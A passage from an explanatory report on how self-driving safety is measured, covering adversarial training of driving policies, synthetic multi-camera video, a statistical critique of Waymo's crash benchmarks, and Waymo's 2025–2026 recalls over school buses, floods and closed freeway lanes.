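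Even the best drivers still crashed in about one in six ordinary recorded scenes, so these experiments compare training methods but provide little evidence of how safe a finished car would be.

A further test used real scenes held out from training and chosen because they were dangerous or unusual. In some, the time to collision fell below 0.4 seconds. Others involved two road users passing the same point less than a second apart, very hard braking or jerky movement, or rare patterns of motion. These are the averages when other traffic could react:

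| Measure | Recorded traffic only | CAT | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a near-miss | 89.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Time when avoiding a collision needed very hard braking | 69.7% | 44.8% | 33.7% |
| Average shortest time to collision | 0.59 s | 0.83 s | 0.99 s |

The near-miss rate excludes collisions, so a driver could lower it by crashing instead. The other two measures also improved, which makes that explanation for the lower rate less likely.

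The test sets seem to be very small. For example, CAT's drivers had a near-miss rate of 85.42 per cent in the hard-braking category, which is 41 out of 48 and consistent with three runs of 16 scenes. Similar arithmetic suggests that the four categories contained between about 16 and 37 scenes each. With 16 scenes, one scene changes the rate by about 6 percentage points. The consistent improvement across categories is encouraging, but its size in any one category is uncertain.

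The ADV-0 paper also proves a lower bound on the driver's return in real traffic:

J(real) ≥ J(adversarial) − (√2 γ V_max / (1 − γ)) × √D

Here γ is the factor that discounts future rewards at each step, V_max is the largest possible value of a situation, and D measures how far the adversary has moved from ordinary traffic. If γ is 0.99, V_max is 50 and D is only 0.01, the bound subtracts about 700 points. The drivers' average returns were below 55, so the resulting guarantee would be useless. The researchers present the bound as motivation for the method, which balances performing well under attack with staying close to ordinary traffic.

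The proof also assumes that real events stay within a limited distance of what the traffic network can generate. The paper calls this assumption strong but necessary for simulation based on data. The assumption covers rare but plausible behaviour and explicitly excludes kinds of anomalies that the network does not model.

### Filling in the missing cameras

Dashcams have recorded many events that no simulator contains. However, a dashcam provides only one camera view, and self-driving software usually needs several synchronised views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative video model to create the missing views.

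Their program first estimates the car's path and the depth of each visible point from the video. It uses the depth to calculate where each point would appear to a camera facing another way. It can use the current frame for the side cameras, but it uses earlier frames for the rear cameras because objects that were once in front of a moving car are later behind it. The video model fills in everything else. It generates the views in order, using neighbouring views to make buildings and vehicles match across the edges.

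Generative world models for driving can also produce video from several cameras, and some generate scenes that never happened. Liu, Chen and colleagues say such models often depend on 3D layouts of the scene, which dashcam videos lack. In OpenLongTail, the rare event comes from a real recording and only the surroundings are synthetic. This avoids unrealistic adversary behavior, but the generated views can still be wrong. For example, they would omit a cyclist who was beside the car but never on camera, even if the driver swerved to avoid them.

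To test the generated views, the researchers used them to train Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia driving model that takes four camera views. Two of the four were real or cropped from the real front view, and two were synthetic. They then ran the model in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D and renders new camera images as the car moves. The test was closed-loop, so a small steering error could grow into a large one.

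The table gives AlpaSim's score, where higher is better, followed by the percentage of scenes with a collision. The second row appears to show a control trained only on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories. The models in the later rows were trained on those trajectories plus rare scenes.

| Training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
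| No extra training | 0.457 (71.4%) | 0.534 (50%) | 0.575 (50%) | 0.683 (50%) | 0.534 (58.8%) |
| Random trajectories | 0.659 (25%) | 0.670 (0%) | 0.733 (0%) | 0.936 (0%) | 0.716 (11.1%) |
| + Nvidia's rare scenes, real views | 0.743 (0%) | 0.688 (0%) | 0.758 (0%) | 0.938 (0%) | 0.764 (0%) |
| + Nvidia's rare scenes, synthetic views | 0.747 (0%) | 0.662 (0%) | 0.717 (0%) | 0.935 (0%) | 0.748 (0%) |
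| + Nvidia's and Waymo's rare scenes, synthetic views | 0.699 (12.5%) | 0.689 (0%) | 0.765 (0%) | 0.950 (0%) | 0.748 (5.6%) |

Synthetic views worked almost as well as real ones, with an average score of 0.748 compared with 0.764. This comparison is the best evidence for the method because the two training sets differ mainly in whether the side views are real.

The paper emphasises the rise in the average score from 0.534 to 0.748. If the second row is the control, random trajectories alone raised the score to 0.716. Adding the synthetic rare scenes then raised it by another 0.032 and eliminated the remaining collisions, all of which were at complex intersections. With these scenes, scores in the other three categories were slightly lower than the control's.

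Adding synthetic views of scenes from Waymo's public dataset of long-tail driving improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but at complex intersections the score fell and a collision reappeared. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the data. Nvidia's rare scenes included 671 examples of cones, closures or other temporary route changes, while Waymo's had 52. Nvidia's also had 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic, while Waymo's had none. The researchers conclude that developers should choose extra data to match the situations they want to improve, which they can do only for weaknesses they already know about.

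The evidence for this explanation is thin because the samples are small. The paper reports 53 test events, but the averages in the table correspond to only 18: eight complex intersections, two scenes with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two work zones. A collision rate of 12.5 per cent at complex intersections would then represent a single scene. Even with no collisions in 18 independent scenes, the true rate could be as high as 15 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

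Dashcam videos could teach a policy about hazards that no engineer has put into a simulator. Liu, Chen and colleagues converted some videos from ordinary drivers' cameras, but they judged the results only by how the generated views looked and did not report training a driving model on them. Once converted, a video of a driver turning back at a flooded street could become a training example, but it would not show how often such floods occur, because people choose which videos to keep and share.

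## Waymo's crash record: what 271 million driverless miles can show

A taxi fleet's record, unlike a collection of dashcam videos, can show how often crashes happen if the operator counts every mile and reports every crash. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the crashes are and how far the fleet has driven.

### How many miles are enough?

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The easiest case is a fleet with no failures, which the 3/n rule from the first section covers. At a rate of λ failures per mile, the chance of no failures in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996. This is about 3, so statisticians call it the rule of three. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate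 is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death.

Other claims need many more miles. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)² deaths, or about 96, by the same reasoning that led the Michigan group to about 30 crashes. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. After 5 billion miles, a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer would have only an even chance of proving it on deaths. An 80 per cent chance takes 11 billion. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need fewer miles:

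| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first mileage in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

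The distances in their third row depend heavily on the size of the improvement. If a fleet's rate is lower than the human one by a fraction A, the distance needed is proportional to (1 − A)/A². Raising A from 20 to 50 per cent therefore cuts the distance by a factor of ten, to about 1.1 billion miles for deaths. Waymo claims improvements well above 50 per cent.

### Three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58

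Waymo publishes the number of rider-only miles it has driven, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Through June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million in five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). It takes its crash data from the reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the US road-safety regulator. It compares its crash count with a human benchmark, the number of crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

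| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.82 per cent. The benchmark must therefore be 55/0.9482, or about 58 crashes, which leaves 3 for Waymo. The rates for individual cities agree, since they imply two such crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

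Three is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or six. To allow for this, statisticians treat the count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, in which a fleet that should average m crashes has k of them with probability e^(−m) × m^k/k!. The exact 95 per cent interval contains every m for which a count of three is not too surprising. At its upper end, the chance of three or fewer is 2.5 per cent:

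e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, so m = 8.77

At its lower end, the chance of three or more is 2.5 per cent:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.025, so m = 0.62

Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1 and 15 per cent of the benchmark, a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. The other intervals in the table come from the same method. None of the three intervals includes uncertainty in the benchmark.

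To overturn the result, the benchmark would have to be too high by more than a factor of 6.6, predicting 58 crashes when the true figure was below 8.77. The calculation assumes that crashes are independent. But Waymo's cars share their software, so one faulty update could cause many crashes in a week, and a Poisson interval calculated from earlier years would not reflect that risk.

### How the benchmark is built

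Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that Waymo knows how often its own cars crash, but finding the right human baseline is harder. Waymo starts with state records of miles driven and police-reported crashes. It keeps only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and excludes freeways, where it has driven little so far. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the benchmark and make Waymo look worse, but it would also compare Waymo's mostly non-freeway driving with human driving that includes freeways.

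Next it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes every 100 miles is no worse than these drivers, but it would seem twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so this mistake would nearly double Waymo's apparent crash rate relative to humans.

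Two corrections then raise the benchmark. The regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Waymo also weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Its riders mostly travel in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often. This adjustment raised the benchmarks by 18 to 29 per cent when Waymo introduced it in 2024, according to the release notes for its data (Waymo, 2025).

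Both corrections are reasonable, but both favour Waymo, so the table recalculates the reduction in injury crashes to show how much it depends on them. The location adjustment uses the 29 per cent figure from 2024. The fourth row deals with a different problem, that an empty robotaxi has no occupants who could be injured.

| Calculation | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| As published | 82% |
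| No location adjustment | 77% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Every Waymo carries a passenger (rough estimate) | 72% |
| All three changes | 47% |

The estimate for empty cars uses figures from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on the federal reports from all operators of automated vehicles. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In one set of 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 44 per cent of those with an occupied car and 14 per cent of those with an empty one, or 28 per cent overall. If someone were hurt in 44 per cent of all crashes, Waymo would have about 1.56 times as many injury crashes. That adjustment is probably too harsh, since cars carrying passengers may also drive on different routes and at different speeds. Waymo replies that its metrics include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy even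 in empty cars. Airbag crashes also fell by 82 per cent, which is good evidence that empty seats explain little of the overall result.

The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks do not correct for unreported crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many there are. If people fail to report some of these crashes, Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks.

Other choices can lower Waymo's count of serious crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if police recorded it that way in their report, and it requests these reports only when it alleged a serious injury or a death in its own filing. A crash that Waymo filed as moderate but police judged serious would apparently be left out, as is any crash whose police report has not arrived by publication. Five missed crashes would raise the total to eight and lower the reduction to 86 per cent.

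Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was legally parked. Police data exclude the same kinds of crashes for human-driven cars, so the two records stay comparable, but neither counts a driver who causes others to crash without being hit.

Outside criticism has changed some of these rules. In 2024 Waymo thanked Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse for questions that had led to changes in its data. The company began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes. It also added a crash with a minibike whose rider had already fallen off and been hurt.

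### Which humans?

The benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars with poor brakes. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even after a large correction for this, Waymo would still have far fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark. If impaired drivers caused half of the 58 expected crashes, and removing those drivers left the mileage unchanged, 29 crashes would remain, and Waymo's 3 would still be 90 per cent below that.

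Insurance claims provide some direct evidence about newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims across 25 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

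Waymo's cars could also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco for human ride-hail drivers, automated cars with a safety driver, and driverless cars. It found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the ride-hail drivers. But Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles under the state's pilot programme, too few to expect even one injury crash at its current rate. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers cover a wide range of crash outcomes, so how its cars compare with professional drivers is still unknown.

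### Results by type of crash

The methods behind Waymo's figures come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The largest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent, and the rate for those that deployed an airbag was 91 per cent lower (76 to 98). Rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, as was the rate of single-vehicle injury crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 per cent reduction in serious injuries across all crash types.

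The study found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers, but this is weak evidence of safety for uncommon types. In the data through June 2026, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against a human benchmark of 13. The Poisson interval for a count of 9 runs from 4.1 to 17.1, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to almost a third above it.

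Other types in the newer data have enough crashes to show a clear pattern:

| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of what remains, and a single careless driver can cause one. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another car about once for every eight times another car struck them. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Automated cars could be provoking some of these crashes by braking abruptly. Jang notes that this would exaggerate the contrast, though the data show no sign of it. Waymo replies that its totals count rear-end crashes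 regardless of fault, so they already include any harm from unexpected stops.

A human crash rate that was too high by some factor would make every type of crash appear to fall by the same proportion, so it could not alone explain this uneven pattern. Jang's comparison avoids mileage by looking only at the mix of crashes. Depending on the definitions used, the share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. Jang classified the crashes with a language model, which matched the federal coding of crash types only 74 per cent of the time. Checks suggest that its errors make the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it is, while the result for turning crashes is less secure.

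### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Federal rules then required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, which a human driver would not normally report to the police. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read the remaining 736 reports from all companies and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. They judged 22 per cent of the crashes reportable.

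IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes 64 of these crashes to Waymo cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. That rate is 68 per cent below the human rate, so human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo itself reports.

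The results by city agree less well. IIHS found reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, it found a crash rate 4 per cent above that of human drivers. In Waymo's data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90 per cent. The two San Francisco figures are not directly comparable, because the IIHS figure covers reportable crashes, most of which injure nobody. Waymo also says that California's police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But that should affect Los Angeles as well, so it can only be part of the explanation.

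IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which the company discloses voluntarily, and for the descriptions of the crashes. In Jang's study, a language model that judged from the written accounts alone which crashes were reportable rejected 18 per cent of those in which an airbag had deployed, because the accounts never mentioned the airbag. A researcher who relied on the text would undercount such crashes too. Robotaxis' expensive sensors create the opposite bias, because even a light knock can cause enough damage to make a crash reportable. IIHS president David Harkey said the results show that these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

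### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, though it says it intends to. Its category "serious injury or worse" includes them, so at most three of the crashes counted there can have killed anyone. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes depends on how many did:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
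| 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

None of these limits is below Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. That figure is only a rough guide, because it counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles and includes freeways and country roads. Even if nobody had died, the record would not prove an improvement. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in March, it would need about four more years to reach 1.1 billion miles, where a halved death rate would probably be detectable.

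In the meantime, the company points to indirect evidence. Speeding, drunk driving and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and its cars avoid all three. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is a reason to expect fewer of the deaths that people cause. But the reconstructions start from human mistakes, so they can't show deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

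### Old software and new roads

Every total above combines miles driven by successive versions of Waymo's software and hardware. The early results include too few crashes to show whether later versions are safer or more dangerous. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles. The rate is now 0.67, but the earlier figure is based on just three crashes. By the interval worked out above, the true rate then could have been anything from 0.09 to 1.23. The mix of cities and the definition of an injury have also changed since.

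Waymo argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. It adds that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic braking, and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. The last point is correct. Waymo's previous release, through March 2026, covered 220.6 million miles and implies the same three serious-injury crashes. The fleet therefore drove about 51 million miles between April and June without another, while the benchmark predicts around ten. By the rule of three, the rate for that quarter was below 0.06 per million miles, at least 70 per cent under the benchmark, assuming no police reports are still outstanding.

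So the software in use that spring was probably safer than human drivers in those cities. Judging whether a new version is safer than the one before it is much harder. Suppose an update doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes. Over ten weeks and 40 million miles, the fleet would still have a 41 per cent chance of no such crash, compared with 64 per cent if the rate had not changed, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the update was safe. Waymo says it assesses each release beforehand with tests of the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations. The public crash record can confirm those assessments only long afterwards, when a newer version may already be on the road.

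The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the fleet is restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo acknowledges that its five areas get no appreciable snow and that its freeway mileage is still small. It argues that a fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly meets pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights, and that its crash rate would not be so low if it handled them badly. This argument is convincing for hazards that occur every week, but a hazard that occurs on average once in a billion miles has about a three-in-four chance of never appearing in 271 million miles.

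The comparison also omits some failures that have already happened. San Antonio, where the flood carried off an empty robotaxi, is not one of the five areas it covers. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that the regulator can act if it doesn't. That answers a charge of hiding crashes, but the totals still leave out failures that aren't crashes, such as a car that stops in a flooded street and blocks traffic.

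## Waymo's floods, school buses and closed freeways: hazards that kept appearing

Most of Waymo's best-known failures of 2025 and 2026 barely affect its crash totals, because the cars usually hit nothing. The cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Each time, Waymo changed its software or restricted where the cars could go, but in several cases the same kind of problem recurred.

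These failures led to five recalls. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall means sending them new software or new limits on where they may drive, and filing a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | drove on before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | software, November 2025 |
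| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | slowed for floodwater but did not stop | restrictions, then a fix that Waymo called complete by October |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | entered freeway construction zones at speed | software, June 2026 |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes | no freeway driving; software still in development |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | moved off after an officer had stopped them | software, finished in November 2026 |

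The vehicle counts overlap because each recall covers most or all of the driverless fleet at the time. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the June figure.

### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and wait until the arm folds back. Waymo also programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", a group that includes buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the new predictions sometimes led a car stopped for a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus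 and drive on to get out of the way.

The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. A change to one component made another behave incorrectly, and a test of either one alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report that a car in Atlanta had pulled out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the software; Waymo later counted 3,067. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. By then the behaviour had led to 12 citations but no collisions. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined,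 according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the correction. No change to the prediction software would have prevented one January violation. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, the car stopped behind a bus but drove on after a remote human agent mistakenly confirmed that no children were present.

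In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 recalled, possibly because some cars have been retired. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. That suggests an improvement, but a citation requires someone to record the violation, and schools were closed for part of that period.

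A separate investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off time, and Waymo reported minor injuries. HeadTopics reports that the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Investigators want to know whether a car should drive more cautiously than that when children are arriving at school.

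### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but many stayed stopped, as they do when a situation is unclear, and requested help from remote staff.

The staff could not keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* ("The traffic lights went out and the robotaxis froze"), which summarises an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed the fire crew on its way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times. Waymo eventually suspended service at the mayor's request,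 and workers had to move about 60 cars by hand.

The help ran out because a small team can serve a large fleet only while the cars get into difficulty at different times. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thousand cars each need two minutes of help once every 20 hours. That comes to 50 requests and 100 minutes of work an hour, so a handful of agents can cope even when several cars call at once. If a power cut makes every car request help every ten minutes, answering the resulting 6,000 requests an hour takes 200 agents.

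### The flood

Waymo had already encountered a flood in San Antonio before the one on 20 April 2026. Traffic Technology Today reports that an empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in another part of the city on 4 April.

Waymo describes the later incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car detected water that it classified as potentially impossible to cross, and it drove on at reduced speed anyway. So the problem was not simply a failure to detect the hazard, but Waymo does not explain in the filing why the car kept going.

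The map and weather restrictions Waymo imposed the same day did not end the problem. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By October Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and it opened its San Antonio service to everyone with the app, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The San Francisco pause over flooded streets came the following month.

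### Closed freeways, April to July

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a construction zone, and on 19 April it happened five more times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Moving over to avoid a hazard beside the car may be right on an open road, but at a lane closure it can take the car in among the workers.

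The next day Waymo stopped freeway service until it could find the causes. On 16 June it began releasing new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and all had the new software four days later. Press accounts such as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* date the return to July.

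### Closed freeways, October and November

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. On 5 November three cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes these as separate occasions. The state's own account, as both CBS News and The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* relate it, is of one incident with three cars.)

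On 6 November a Waymo car encountered a traffic break, in which California Highway Patrol vehicles hold back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. The car tried to pass the patrol vehicles, and Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder.

That day Waymo reduced the stretches of freeway where its cars might encounter a closure. On 9 November three more cars entered lanes that crews had coned off, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets and, on 19 November, filed the two recalls.

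On 8 May, an officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, cross traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. In Markov decision process terms, the camera image at that moment did not capture the whole state. The correct action depended on an instruction that was no longer visible, so the policy needed some record of it.

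### A rare event every week

A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet a hazard that occurs once every 10 million miles about once in 770 years. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it meets such a hazard every two or three weeks. At that scale, failures that a careful engineer might reasonably dismiss as too rare to matter regularly make the news.

The 11 closed-lane incidents happened over 40 days. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in that time, or one incident per roughly 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, since much of that driving was on city streets. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, but police mostly learn of it when somebody crashes, so there is no good figure to compare with Waymo's.

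Growth adds to the effect. A fleet that doubles its mileage must halve its incident rate per mile to keep the number of incidents from rising. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data showed a falling crash rate per mile. The rate is more useful to a passenger deciding whether to get in, but a fire department needs the total to plan for blocked streets.

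### Many cars with one driver

If each of a hundred human drivers has an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a badly marked closure, one of them will drive in on average, and the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. A hundred identical cars running the same policy and receiving the same view will either all misread the closure or all read it correctly. If the cars misread 1 per cent of such closures, the average is still one entry per closure, but all hundred cars drive into one closure in a hundred and none enters the other 99.

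Real cars fall somewhere between these extremes, because they arrive in different lanes and with different vehicles around them. But Waymo's spring incidents were clearly bunched. All 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May fell on just three days, with one on the first, five on the second and seven on the third. If the incidents had been independent and equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of at least one day having seven or more would have been about three in a million.

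The bunching makes a count of incidents a less precise estimate of the underlying average. With 13 independent incidents, a 95 per cent Poisson interval for that average runs from about half the observed number to 1.7 times it. If each day's incidents had a single cause, there were only three independent events, and the interval runs from a fifth of the observed number to almost three times it. A clean record is also less reassuring, because the hundred identical cars would usually pass many closures before anyone learned that one type confused them.

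The school-bus failure was an even clearer case because it came from a software release. The cars all got worse at handling school buses at the same time, when Waymo installed the August version.

Shared software also has a large advantage. Once a correction was ready, Waymo could install it in every car within two weeks, whereas nobody can change the habits of several thousand human drivers that quickly. The benefit depends on how many situations the correction covers.

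### When a fix covers one version of a hazard

A driving program may encounter the freeway incidents as several different hazards rather than one. In Phoenix the cars ignored signs at ramps. In the Bay Area in May they passed between cones. In November one tried to overtake moving patrol vehicles, where there was no construction zone for the June software to recognise. Better information about planned closures does not help a car at a roadblock set up less than five minutes earlier. KataGo's developer similarly found that practice against one kind of cyclic attack left the program open to slightly different ones.

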